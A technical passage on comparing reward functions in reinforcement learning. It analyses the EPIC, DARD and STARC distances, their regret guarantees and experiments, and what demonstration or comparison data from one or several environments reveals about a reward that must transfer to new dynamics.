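J₁ is the expected return under R₁, and the maximum and minimum are over all policies. If a distance is sound, a small value guarantees that an agent loses only a small share of what it could have gained. Skalse and colleagues proved that EPIC is unsound in every environment.

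A variant of the A, B, C example shows that the loss can be total even when the distance is tiny. The true rewards for arriving in A, B and C are (1, 0, 100) and the learned ones are (0, 1, 100), again with uniform coverage. Canonicalising subtracts the mean, giving about (−32.7, −33.7, 66.3) for the true reward and (−33.7, −32.7, 66.3) for the learned one. The large value for C dominates both, so the correlation is about 0.99985 and the EPIC distance is about 0.009.

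This small distance is appropriate when the agent can reach C, because the best policy under either reward goes there. Suppose instead that the agent starts in A and the way to C is blocked. The best policy under the true reward stays in A and earns 1 per step, for a return of 10 with γ = 0.9. The best policy under the learned reward moves to B and earns 0. The regret is therefore 10, which is the full attainable range.

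Raising the reward for C makes the distance smaller without helping the agent.

| Reward for C in both functions | EPIC distance | ‖R_A‖₂ | Regret with C blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0087 | 58 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.00087 | 577 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.000087 | 5,774 | 10 |

If the table continues, the distance goes to zero while the regret stays equal to the attainable range, so no constant U can satisfy the definition for every row. The bound of Gleave and colleagues still holds in every row, but it stays at about 2,200, far above 10, because the product of the distance and ‖R_A‖₂ stays at about 0.5.

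The example relies on an unreachable state that still counts in the comparison. Skalse and colleagues assume that every state is reachable, so their proof instead puts the large common reward in an S'-redistribution, which leaves the average reward for each state and action unchanged. For example, a redistribution might add 100 for one outcome of an action and −100 for another that is equally likely. The proof starts with a reward R and its opposite −R, which rank all policies in opposite orders. It scales both down until they are tiny, then adds the same large S'-redistribution to each. Under the dynamics in question, the addition changes no policy's return, so the two rewards still rank policies in opposite orders. But the addition now makes up nearly all of both functions, so the distance between them is almost zero.

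The proof covers every distance that removes only shaping and scale, however it removes the shaping. The problem seems to extend beyond these distances. After rescaling, both rewards in the table approach (0, 0, 1) as the reward for C grows, so any distance that ignores scale and dynamics and changes smoothly with the rewards must go to zero, even though the agent's loss is total when C is blocked. A distance that returned 1 for every pair of rewards that rank policies differently in some environment would be sound in all environments, but it would be useless for comparing learned rewards.

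Whether this is a defect depends on what the user wants to know. Suppose that C scores −100 instead, because entering C means hitting a person, and that A and B differ by a minute's delay. The distance is again about 0.009. A user who worries mainly about accidents could fairly call the two rewards close, even for a building with no people in it. But if the robot will only work in that building, its whole task is to choose between A and B, and the learned reward ranks them in the wrong order. An engineer who asks whether a reward will transfer to a particular environment usually cares about the choices the robot will face there.

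### What a large distance guarantees

A large EPIC distance does not guarantee high regret. Gleave and colleagues argue that no distance between rewards can bound regret from below in arbitrary environments. Their example is an environment that moves the agent to a random state regardless of its action. All policies then have the same expected return, so regret is zero however much the rewards differ. The example works only if the rewards ignore the action, since an agent penalized for using energy could still increase its return by choosing actions that use less. But one pair of different rewards with zero regret is enough to support the argument, so the conclusion still holds.

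Skalse and colleagues ask for something weaker, which they call completeness. A distance is complete in a given environment if there is a positive constant L such that, for all rewards R₁ and R₂, there are two policies where π₂ does at least as well as π₁ under R₂ and

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

A large distance then implies that optimising the learned reward could do substantial harm, at least from some starting policy. The definition also requires a distance of zero when both rewards are indifferent between all policies. A distance that takes the dynamics into account can meet this requirement in the random environment, as the distances of Skalse and colleagues do.

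EPIC is not complete either. Skalse and colleagues prove this with two rewards that have a nonzero EPIC distance even though they rank policies in the same order under any dynamics and starting states. This appears to contradict the theorem of Ng and colleagues that potential shaping is the only addition to a reward that always preserves optimal policies.

The pair consists of two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, that are zero except when the agent takes action a₁ in state s₁. In that case, R₁ gives 1 if the agent stays in s₁, a small positive number ε if it moves to s₂, and 0 if it moves anywhere else. R₂ swaps the values for staying in s₁ and moving to s₂. A policy's return under either function is the discounted number of times it takes a₁ in s₁, multiplied by the average reward for doing so. The dynamics determine this average, which can differ between R₁ and R₂ but is the same for all policies.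 The average is either positive under both functions or zero under both, so R₁ and R₂ always agree on which policy is better.

With two states, two actions, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and uniform coverage, the EPIC distance between the two reward functions is 0.70, almost the same as for unrelated rewards.

The two theorems are compatible. Ng and colleagues prove that if an added reward F is not potential shaping, then *some* reward and *some* dynamics exist for which adding F makes every optimal policy suboptimal. Skalse and colleagues prove that one particular pair of rewards, R₁ and R₂, order policies the same way under *all* dynamics. The difference F = R₂ − R₁ is −0.9 for staying in s₁ and +0.9 for moving to s₂. Adding F to R₁ never changes the order of policies, but adding it to another reward can. Consider a reward that gives 0.45 for a₁ in s₁ wherever the agent lands, in an environment where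 a₁ leaves the agent in s₁. Before F is added, the agent should always take a₁. Afterwards a₁ gives −0.45, and the agent should never take it.

EPIC treats two rewards as equivalent only if they differ by shaping and scale. This is the right rule for terms that must be safe to add to any reward, but it treats some pairs as different even though they agree in every environment. Such pairs may be rare among learned rewards, since this example depends on rewarding a single action in a single state. Pairs that agree in one particular environment are much more common, and EPIC also treats those as different, as it did with the Feasibility reward and the ground truth in Bouncing Balls.

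## Distances built for one known environment: STARC

Skalse and colleagues designed Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) to be both sound and complete by their definitions. EPIC is neither, partly because it counts reward differences that cannot affect an agent under the dynamics it faces. A STARC distance is specific to one environment, so computing it requires knowing that environment's transition dynamics or being able to sample from them.

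### Three steps

STARC is a family of distances with three steps in common.

1. Canonicalise: replace each reward with one representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution, using a linear function.
2. Normalise: divide each canonical reward by its size under some norm, such as L2. If the canonical reward is zero everywhere, leave it alone.
3. Measure: take the distance between the two results, using a norm or any metric that stays within constant factors of one.

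EPIC follows the same pattern, but its first step removes only shaping. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order under given dynamics exactly when they differ by some combination of shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling. A STARC distance is therefore zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order in that environment.

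S'-redistribution also covers any change to the reward on impossible transitions, because these have probability zero and add nothing to the average. The Feasibility reward in Bouncing Balls differs from the ground truth only by noise on impossible moves, so the STARC distance between them is 0, compared with 0.642 under EPIC. The STARC distance is also 0 between the two rewards that swap the values of staying in s₁ and moving to s₂. These rewards always rank policies alike, but their EPIC distance is 0.70.

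Most of a reward function has no effect on how it ranks policies. With 32 states and 4 actions, a reward has 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 entries. Removing shaping, as EPIC does, eliminates 32 dimensions and leaves 4,064. Removing S'-redistribution as well leaves only the 96 that affect the ranking.

### The value-based canonical form

Skalse and colleagues give a canonical form that an engineer can estimate in large environments:

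C(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')].

S' is a next state drawn from the environment's dynamics for s and a. V(s) is the expected return under R of an agent that starts in s and follows a fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. Any policy works, as long as it is the same for both rewards.

Averaging over S' removes the effect of S'-redistribution, which by definition leaves this average unchanged. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), because the shaping terms along any trajectory add up to −Φ(s). The formula subtracts V(s) and adds γV(S'), so both parts of the shaping term cancel. The result is the advantage of action a over the average behaviour of the fixed policy.

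In the A, B, C example, the true rewards for arriving in the three states are (2, 1, 0) and the learned ones are (2, 0, 1). An agent that moves at random earns 1 per step on average under either reward, so with γ = 0.9 every state has a value of 10. The canonical reward for moving to a state with reward r is r − 10 + 9 = r − 1, which gives (1, 0, −1) for the true rewards and (1, −1, 0) for the learned ones. EPIC produced the same canonical rewards.

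The agreement arises because EPIC's formula can also be written with a value function, that of an imaginary environment where every action sends the agent to a random state drawn from D_S and the policy draws its actions from D_A. In that environment, the value of s is the average reward for leaving s plus a constant. Substituting these values for V in R(s, a, s') − V(s) + γV(s') gives exactly EPIC's formula. The value-based form instead takes V from the real environment, and it also averages the result over the real next states.

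To estimate the distance in a large environment, Skalse and colleagues propose the following procedure.

1. Run the fixed policy and, for each reward, train a network to predict V. Each update moves the prediction for a state towards the reward received plus γ times the prediction for the next state.
2. Draw states and actions, sample next states from the environment, and average R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S') over them.
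3. Estimate the size of each canonical reward from the same sample, divide by it, and compute the distance between the two lists.

The procedure never needs the transition probabilities themselves, only samples. It also avoids searching for a good policy, since the policy stays fixed throughout.

Skalse and colleagues also suggest, wrongly for STARC, that an engineer could compute V in an entirely different environment, chosen for convenience. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, and a redistribution adds 1 to the reward for one and subtracts 1 from the reward for the other. This changes no value in the real environment, but it raises V in a substitute environment where only the first outcome occurs, so the canonical reward changes even though the original and redistributed rewards are equivalent. The suggestion works for a canonical form that removes only shaping, because shaping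 lowers V(s) by Φ(s) under any dynamics.

### Policies as points, rewards as directions

STARC's geometry is based on the occupancy measure of a policy, which lists how often the policy makes each transition, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected return is the sum over all transitions of occupancy times reward. Each policy is therefore a point in a space with one dimension per transition, and a reward is a direction in which return increases. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces and a finite number of corners.

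The polytope is a triangle if the agent makes a single choice between A, B and C. Each corner is a policy that always makes the same choice, and the policy that chooses among the three with equal probability is the point in the middle. A reward is a vector in three dimensions, but only its component parallel to the plane of the triangle affects the ranking of policies. This component is (1, 0, −1) for the true reward and (1, −1, 0) for the learned reward, and the angle between the two is 60 degrees.

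Blocking A shrinks the triangle to the edge between B and C, along which the two rewards point in opposite directions. Blocking C instead leaves only the edge between A and B, along which the two rewards point the same way. The table gives the STARC distance for the repeated version of the task, with L2 norms and half the L2 distance as the final measure, so the scale runs from 0 to 1.

| Layout | STARC distance | EPIC distance, uniform coverage | Regret of an optimal policy for the learned reward |
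|---|---|---|---|
| All states open | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C blocked | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A blocked | 1 | 0.5 | 10, the full attainable range |

Projecting rewards onto the directions in which the polytope extends is a valid canonicalisation, and every STARC distance is within constant factors of the angle between the two projections. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) says that, on the scale from 0 to 1, a distance near 0 means nearly the same ranking of policies, near 1 means nearly the opposite ranking, and near 0.5 means rewards at right angles, which includes almost all pairs. But the formula puts rewards at right angles at 0.71, because the distance is half the gap between two vectors of length 1, which is √2 at right angles. EPIC gives the same value to unrelated rewards. A distance of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees.

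### The theorems

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete. Soundness means that a small distance limits the share of the attainable return that an agent can lose by switching to a policy that scores at least as well under the learned reward. Completeness means that if the distance is large, some such switch would lose a large share.

The proof of soundness begins like that of EPIC's regret bound. If two normalised rewards are close, every policy has nearly the same return under both, so a policy change that does not lower return under the learned reward can lose only a little under the normalised true reward. The last step multiplies this loss by the size of the canonical true reward to convert it back to the original scale. STARC bounds that size by a constant times the attainable range, the best return minus the worst, because a canonical reward under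 which all policies do equally well must be zero. EPIC's canonical rewards lack this property, as the example with a large reward in an unreachable state showed.

The proof of completeness is geometric. A large distance implies a large angle between the normalised rewards, and projecting them onto the polytope can shrink that angle only by a bounded factor. The polytope contains a ball of fixed size, and that ball contains two policies, on opposite sides, that have equal return under the learned reward. Because the true reward points in a different direction, their true returns differ, and the difference grows with the angle.

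A distance of 0.5 is reasonable in the all-open layout, although an optimal policy for the learned reward has no regret there. The learned reward gives an average of 1 per step both to an agent that splits its time equally between A and B and to one that always goes to C. Switching from the first behavior to the second leaves the learned reward unchanged but lowers the true reward from 1.5 to 0 per step, a loss of 15 out of an attainable range of 20. An agent whose training stops early could make a change like this.

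Soundness also rules out the kind of failure DARD had in the lobby with two corridors, where it gave a distance of 0 even though the learned reward swapped the values of rooms X and Y. The value-based STARC distance, with a random policy, is 0.64, because V at each corridor depends on the value of the room the corridor leads to.

By the third theorem, any two distances d₁ and d₂ that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors. Since d₁ is complete, it is at most a constant times the worst-case loss, and since d₂ is sound, that loss is at most a constant times d₂. So d₁ is at most a constant times d₂, and swapping the two gives the reverse bound. Skalse and colleagues conclude that STARC essentially settles how to measure the distance between rewards.

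That conclusion is too strong for practical purposes, because the constants may be large and depend on the environment. They can be small for a well-chosen member of the family. If the normalising step divides by the attainable range and the distance is the largest gap on any transition, the proof gives

share of the attainable range lost ≤ 2d/(1 − γ).

In the all-open layout, d is 0.05 and γ is 0.9, so the bound is 100%, while the true worst case is the 75% loss just described. For the same pair, the bound of Gleave and colleagues was about 2,800 against a range of 20, though theirs had to hold for all dynamics. However, finding the attainable range requires finding the best and worst policies for both rewards, which is the work a distance is supposed to save.

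### Random environments

Skalse and colleagues tested how well the distances track regret in 192 randomly generated environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. Each action could lead to about five of the 32 states. The rewards were random numbers for every transition, including impossible ones, and half of them received random shaping. Almost all pairs of random rewards are nearly at right angles to each other, so the researchers moved from one reward in each pair to the other in 16 equal steps, which gave 49,152 comparisons at many different distances.

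For each comparison they found the optimal policy under each reward and measured how much return it lost under the other, as a share of the attainable range. They then correlated the average of the two losses, the regret, with 222 distances (223 measures counting the regret itself), each combining a canonical form, a norm for normalising and a norm for measuring. The table shows a selection. "Weighted" means that each transition counts in proportion to its probability, so impossible transitions do not count.

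| Canonical form | L2 for both steps | L1 for both steps | Weighted L1 for both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.598 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.835 |
| Value-based, removing only shaping | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.867 |
| Value-based, full (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

The value-based STARC form did better than EPIC's form in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. But much of the difference between the published versions comes from their norms. Replacing L2 with L1 closes almost half of EPIC's gap to the L2 version of STARC, and weighting the norm closes two thirds of it. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a measure that is not a STARC distance. It removes only shaping and uses a weighted norm. Skalse and colleagues suggest that weighting by the dynamics has much the same effect as removing S'-redistribution.

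The STARC distances ranged from 0.707 to 0.873 depending on the norms, although by the theorem they are all equivalent up to constant factors. An engineer who chose the norms badly would do worse than with plain EPIC.

The way the researchers generated the rewards probably makes EPIC look better than it is. They moved from one reward to another in equal steps, so differences on impossible transitions grew along with differences on possible ones, and an error on an impossible transition was still evidence of regret. But a learned reward can be accurate on every possible transition and useless on the rest, as the regression reward in Bouncing Balls nearly was.

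This experiment does not test transfer, because in each environment the researchers used the same dynamics to compute DARD, STARC and the regret. Computing STARC with one set of dynamics and the regret with another would have shown how quickly STARC's advantage disappears when the dynamics change.

High correlations in small random environments may not carry over to realistic tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* computed EPIC distances between rewards written by language models and a reference reward on simulated robot tasks. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on the other, although it reached ±0.4 on individual tasks. The transitions came from a competent policy, so their coverage was narrow, and the study did not test STARC.

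### Estimates for a robot arm

Skalse and colleagues also estimated a STARC distance in Reacher, a simulated robot arm, where the state is continuous and exact calculation is impossible. The ground-truth reward penalises distance from the target and large actions. They used L2 norms and did not halve the distance, so it ranges from 0 to 2, and rewards at right angles are 1.41 apart.

| Reward compared with the ground truth | Estimate | Exact or expected value |
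|---|---|---|
| Ground truth with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| Ground truth plus a second, less important target | 1.26 | small |
| Random linear function | 1.38 | about 1.41 |
| Ground truth multiplied by −1 | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimates are in the right order, but the first is far too high. Skalse and colleagues explain that the calculation adds up absolute values, so noise always increases the distance. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the last estimate is too low. Converted into correlations, the four estimates are about 0.60, 0.21, 0.05 and −0.46, where the first and last should be 1 and −1. The errors seem to move every pair towards zero correlation, as one would expect if the networks that predict V make separate errors for each reward.

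They consider the errors harmless for ranking rewards. This may be true for four rewards as different as these, but the regret bound applies to the exact distance, so it can't be used with an estimate that gives 0.90 for two equivalent rewards. EPIC's sampling method avoids this problem because it gives equivalent rewards a distance of zero even from a tiny batch.

The paper's appendix defines another reward for Reacher that equals the ground truth on possible moves and is random on impossible ones. STARC should have its clearest advantage over EPIC on this reward, but the results table doesn't include it.

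### Which dynamics to use

Skalse and colleagues do not regard STARC's dependence on the dynamics as a meaningful limitation. They argue that the distance can be computed from samples of the environment, which reinforcement learning requires anyway, and that for a new environment an engineer can compute it with that environment's dynamics.

The second reason is sound when the engineer has the new environment or a good simulator of it. In the table of layouts, STARC computed with A blocked gives the appropriate distance of 1, while EPIC stays at 0.5. But an engineer with that simulator could also test transfer by training a policy in it. Unlike this retraining test, STARC does not depend on whether a training algorithm finds a good policy, and it covers every pair of policies instead of one. It also probably takes less computation, since predicting the value of a fixed policy is usually easier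 than finding an optimal one.

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends distances for offline evaluation, where a dataset already contains ground-truth rewards and nobody has to train a policy. STARC fits this use less well than the survey implies, because a log recorded by one fixed policy can be used to estimate V only for the dynamics it was recorded under.

STARC cannot use the new environment's dynamics when that environment is unknown. A company that sells a household robot, for example, cannot sample the floors and doors of every customer's home in advance. Using the training dynamics instead can be worse than using none. STARC gives a distance of 0 when computed with C blocked, but if the robot then works where A is blocked, it loses everything it could have gained. EPIC with uniform coverage gives 0.5 in both environments, which is a poor estimate of the regret in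 either but does show that the rewards are not equivalent.

If the engineer can list the possible environments, they can compute a STARC distance for each and take the largest. This maximum is still a pseudometric, and a small value limits the loss in every environment on the list. But it is pessimistic, since it equals 1 over the three layouts even though an optimal policy for the learned reward has no regret in two of them. As the list grows, more pairs of rewards have a distance close to 1.

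### Versions without the dynamics

In an appendix, Skalse and colleagues describe "EPIC-like" distances, which keep STARC's three steps but ignore the dynamics. The canonical form removes only shaping, and the normalising and measuring steps allow the same choices as in STARC. EPIC is one such distance. Another combines the divergence-free form of Jenner and colleagues with L2 norms, and in the random environments its correlation with regret was 0.778, the same as EPIC's.

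Like EPIC, every EPIC-like distance gives a limit on regret relative to the size of the true reward, and this limit holds for all dynamics and starting states. But a loss within that limit may still be everything the agent could have earned. No EPIC-like distance is sound in any environment, and none is complete, since each gives a positive distance between some pairs of rewards that rank policies identically under all dynamics.

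A better distance for unknown dynamics would at least give zero to those pairs. Designing one requires knowing exactly which rewards rank policies alike under all possible dynamics, and Skalse and Abate leave that question open. They answer a stricter version, in which two rewards must rank all probability distributions over trajectories from the same starting state in the same order. Two rewards meet this condition only if they differ by shaping, positive scaling, or both. But some of those distributions cannot arise from any policy in any environment, so the condition counts some rewards as different even though they rank policies alike in every environment.

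## What data from one environment reveals about another

Several different reward functions can be consistent with the same data, no matter how much is collected, and the learning method has to return one of them. The choice often makes no difference in the environment that produced the data, but it can matter a great deal after the dynamics change, because some of these rewards are equivalent only under the old dynamics.

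### An error that the old dynamics hide

An agent chooses once between two actions, and then the episode ends. Action a leads to X or Y with equal chance, and action b always leads to Z. The true rewards are 2 for X, 0 for Y and 0.5 for Z. A learned reward gives 0 for X, 2 for Y and 0.5 for Z. Under both functions, a is worth 1 on average and b is worth 0.5, so the functions differ only by S'-redistribution. An expert behaves the same way under either, so no number of demonstrations in this environment can distinguish them.

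Suppose a now leads to X with probability 0.9. The true value of a rises to 1.8, but its value under the learned reward falls to 0.2. An agent trained on the learned reward picks b and gets 1.3 less true reward than it would from a.

The STARC distance between the two rewards is 0 under the old dynamics and 1, the maximum, under the new ones. The EPIC distance, with uniform coverage and γ = 0.9, is 0.83 under both. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* treats such large distances between equivalent rewards as a flaw in EPIC. For a given set of dynamics, S'-redistribution alone can turn any reward into two rewards whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to 1, although no demonstration under those dynamics could distinguish them. But the large distance can be a useful warning if the dynamics may change.

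Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the error can be arbitrarily large. For any state and action whose transition probabilities differ between the old and new environments, some S'-redistribution of the true reward gives any chosen average reward under the new dynamics. In the example, action a leads to X or Y with equal probability under the old dynamics, so a reward of x for X and 2 − x for Y always averages 1. Under the new dynamics, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, so the average is 0.9x + 0.1(2 − x) = 0.2 + 0.8x, which can take any value depending on x.

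The theorem shows that a bad reward is among the candidates, but a learning method may not produce it. Many methods are biased toward small rewards, and the smallest candidate here gives 1 to both X and Y. An agent trained on it still correctly chooses a. It would also choose a if the probability of reaching X fell to 0.1, even though a would then be worth only 0.2, so its success depends on how the dynamics change.

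### Which data leave which ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues worked out what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward function, given unlimited data and people who behave exactly as the learning method assumes.

| Data from one environment | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| The policy of a perfect expert, including every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
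| Demonstrations by a noisy expert, who takes better actions more often | Shaping, S'-redistribution, and rewards on unreachable transitions |
| Exact returns of complete trajectories | Shaping with zero potential in all starting states, and rewards on unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and rewards on unreachable transitions |
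| Noisy comparisons of pieces of trajectories, of any length | Rewards on impossible transitions |

Demonstrations cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by S'-redistribution, because an expert chooses actions, and the value of an action is an average over its outcomes. In a comparison, a person judges outcomes directly. In the example, a person who compares a trajectory that ends in X with one that ends in Y chooses between returns of 2 and 0. Under a common model of noisy answers, the person prefers the first with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. The learned reward predicts 12%, so a few dozen answers would show that it is wrong.

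The noise in the answers helps here because how often a person prefers one trajectory to another shows how much better it is. A person who never errs reveals only the order. The order X, Z, Y also fits a reward of 2 for X, 0 for Y and 1.5 for Z. Under that reward b is worth more than a, so an agent trained on it would choose wrongly even if the dynamics stayed the same. The benefit of noise depends on people erring in the way the model assumes, which Skalse and colleagues list as a limitation of their analysis.

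Comparisons therefore still apply when the probabilities of familiar outcomes change, but they provide no information about outcomes that were impossible before, such as entering room C, whose door was locked.

### Wrong assumptions about the expert

An IRL method has to assume how the expert chooses actions given its reward, including the expert's discount factor and the dynamics it acts under. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves that if either the assumed discount factor or the assumed dynamics are wrong, however slightly, the inferred reward can be at a STARC distance of 0.5 from the true one.

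The paper illustrates the discount-factor result with an agent that can go from s₀ to s₂ directly or through s₁. If the method assumes a discount factor of 0.90, it cannot distinguish the true reward from one that adds 90 to the move from s₀ to s₁ and subtracts 100 from the move from s₁ to s₂, because 90 − 0.90 × 100 = 0. But if the expert's discount factor is really 0.89, the altered reward raises the detour's value by 90 − 0.89 × 100 = 1. Scaling up both changes makes this difference arbitrarily large.

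The paper's example for dynamics is a slippery grid, where moving right takes the agent right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each outcome. Another could give −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If the rewards for moving left are the negatives of these, an expert on the slippery grid acts identically under both. On a grid without slipping, an agent moves right under the first reward and left under the second.

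These theorems concern the worst reward that fits the data, and some of the counterexamples need large rewards that almost cancel. According to the paper, a restricted set of rewards might avoid the problem if the set still contains the true one. Limiting the size of the rewards is not enough, because two rewards of equal size can share one large shaping term and differ only in the sign of a tiny remainder. A noisy expert acts almost at random under either reward, so a small error in the estimate of its policy can reverse the inferred sign. Any estimate from a finite set of demonstrations contains such errors.

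Under the standard models, a wrong assumption about how noisy the expert is does no harm, because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward.

### When a reward that depends only on the state transfers

AIRL obtains its state-only rewards by splitting what it learns into two parts,

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s),

and passing only g to the new environment. The function h is there to absorb shaping. Fu and colleagues proved that if the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, then at the optimum g is the true reward plus a constant, and h is the value function plus a constant. They also state a converse, that only state-only rewards can be correct under all dynamics, which overlooks shaped rewards that take the real next state as an input.

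A learned reward that depends only on the state can still be wrong when the dynamics are random. In the example, the true and learned rewards both depend only on the end state, but the expert's behavior cannot reveal which is right. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives the exact condition for a noisy expert, and *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) restates it as a test on a matrix. For each state, the rows of the matrix are the next-state probabilities of one action minus those of each other action. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the rank of the matrix, its number of independent rows, is one less than the number of states. The example has four states, so the rank must be 3, but it is only 1 because the starting state is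 the only one that offers a real choice, which gives a single nonzero row.

### Demonstrations from several environments

If the reward may depend on the action as well, one environment is never enough in the standard setting, where the task has no deadline. Cao and colleagues assume an expert that maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied, with weight λ. For any function v over states, the reward

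r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(S')]

produces the observed policy π, where the average is over next states under the old dynamics. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 100 rewards to find. The policy supplies 80 independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state sum to 1, and the other 20 are the free values of v. Two candidates differ by the shaping that a state-action reward can absorb from the old dynamics. This is why a restriction to states and actions does not solve the problem, even though it rules out S'-redistribution by itself.

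A second expert with the same reward, acting under different dynamics or with a different discount factor, supplies a second set of equations. Cao and colleagues proved that the two experts together determine the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough. Rolland and colleagues expressed this condition as another rank test, which an engineer can run before collecting any data. If only the discount factor differs, the test reduces to the one for state-only rewards.

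In the example, data from both environments can reveal the difference between the rewards of X and Y. Suppose the engineer knows that only the end states carry reward, and that the expert chooses between actions with probabilities proportional to e raised to their values. The expert picks a in 62% of episodes in the first environment, where a leads to X half the time, and in 79% in the second, where a leads to X with probability 0.9. The learned reward predicts 43% in the second environment. The expert's two percentages give the value of a relative to b in each environment. Dividing the change in this relative value by 0.4 gives the difference between the rewards of X and Y.

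Rolland and colleagues prove that when an environment has a variable that evolves on its own, such as the weather or customer demand, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward fully. For example, a bonus for rainy days cannot be inferred from behaviour, because the agent cannot make it rain. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the weather remains outside the agent's control, since the bonus adds the same amount to every policy's return. Transfer therefore does not require full identification, and Rolland and colleagues give a separate condition under which any reward that fits two experts leads to an optimal policy in a third environment.

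A deadline can take the place of a second environment. Cao and colleagues show that the way an expert's choices shift as a deadline approaches can determine the reward up to a constant, if the task has a fixed length and a known final reward, and the reward does not change over time. There must also be a single time at which the agent could be in any state, and its possible action sequences must lead to sufficiently varied paths.

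These results assume that the reward depends only on the state and action. Skalse and Abate point out that such analyses miss the ambiguity that arises when the reward can also depend on the next state. Each environment then provides at most one average reward for each state and action. If an action has three possible outcomes, each with its own reward, two environments provide at most two averages, which is too few to determine all three rewards.

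### How different the environments must be

The rank tests assume that the engineer knows the experts' policies exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, two environments can pass the tests and still be too similar to be useful. In the example, suppose a leads to X with probability 0.51 in the second environment instead of 0.9. With 10,000 demonstrations in each environment, the estimate of the difference between the rewards of X and Y has a standard error of about 2.9, larger than the true difference of 2. With a probability of 0.9, the standard error is 0.08.

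*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example where this makes a learned reward transfer poorly. There are two states, and the true reward is 1 in one and 0 in the other, while the learned reward swaps these values. In one training environment the actions have no effect, so the expert acts at random under either reward. In the other they have an effect of size β. The rank test succeeds for every β above zero, but if β is tiny, the expert's behaviour is almost optimal under the swapped reward as well. In a new environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the good state, a policy trained on the learned reward earns about 4.8 less than the 10 it would earn by staying there forever.

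They replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. The rewards that an expert cannot distinguish from zero form a flat subspace, which tilts when the dynamics change. Two such subspaces always share one direction, the constant rewards, so the first of the angles between them is zero. The second, θ, measures how nearly they share another. If each expert's regret under the learned reward is at most ε̂, a policy trained on that reward loses at most

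ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2))

in any environment, where η and σ depend on the expert's randomness and on the size of the problem. Doubling a small angle cuts the bound to about a quarter.

This bound, like EPIC's regret bound, is extremely loose. For the usual entropy bonus with γ = 0.9, two actions, rewards of at most 1 and a bonus weight of 1, two of its factors alone multiply to about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large, and show that a different bonus, the Tsallis entropy, removes the exponential growth. Their experiments support the bound's dependence on the angle more than the size of its constant. They learned rewards on a grid from two experts, one pushed by a north wind and one by an east wind, and tested those rewards under a south wind and with shifted controls. Stronger wind increased the angle and improved transfer to both test settings.

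A reward learned from a single expert also provably transfers to dynamics close to the old ones, with a loss that depends on the largest angle between the two subspaces and on how far apart the allowed rewards can be. This is consistent with the theorem that a reward can have any average after even the smallest change, because that theorem puts no limit on the size of the rewards. If the probability of reaching X changes only from 0.5 to 0.51, the learned value of a is 0.98 + 0.02x, which falls below the value of b only if x is less than −24, so a method that never produces rewards that low is safe against this change.

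### Choosing where to watch the expert

If data from two similar environments reveals little, an engineer should choose the environments deliberately. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an algorithm for a learner that can place the agent in any environment. The number of environments the algorithm needs to determine a reward over d states to accuracy ε grows only with log(d/ε).

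Real laboratories have a fixed list of environments and pay for each demonstration. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this case in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It cycles through the list until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly requests a demonstration in the environment that would reveal most about what is still uncertain. They prove that the loss in any environment on the list shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. In an environment off the list, the loss has a second term that more demonstrations cannot reduce, because it comes from differences between rewards that matter there but that no environment on the list reveals.

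The tests used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations, either spread over ten training environments or all from one of them, and was then tested on 1,000 unseen environments. In some tests the training environments all differed from one another by about the same amount, and in others some pairs differed more than others. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100.

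| Method | Equally different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Cycling first, then active choice | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying the expert's policy in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

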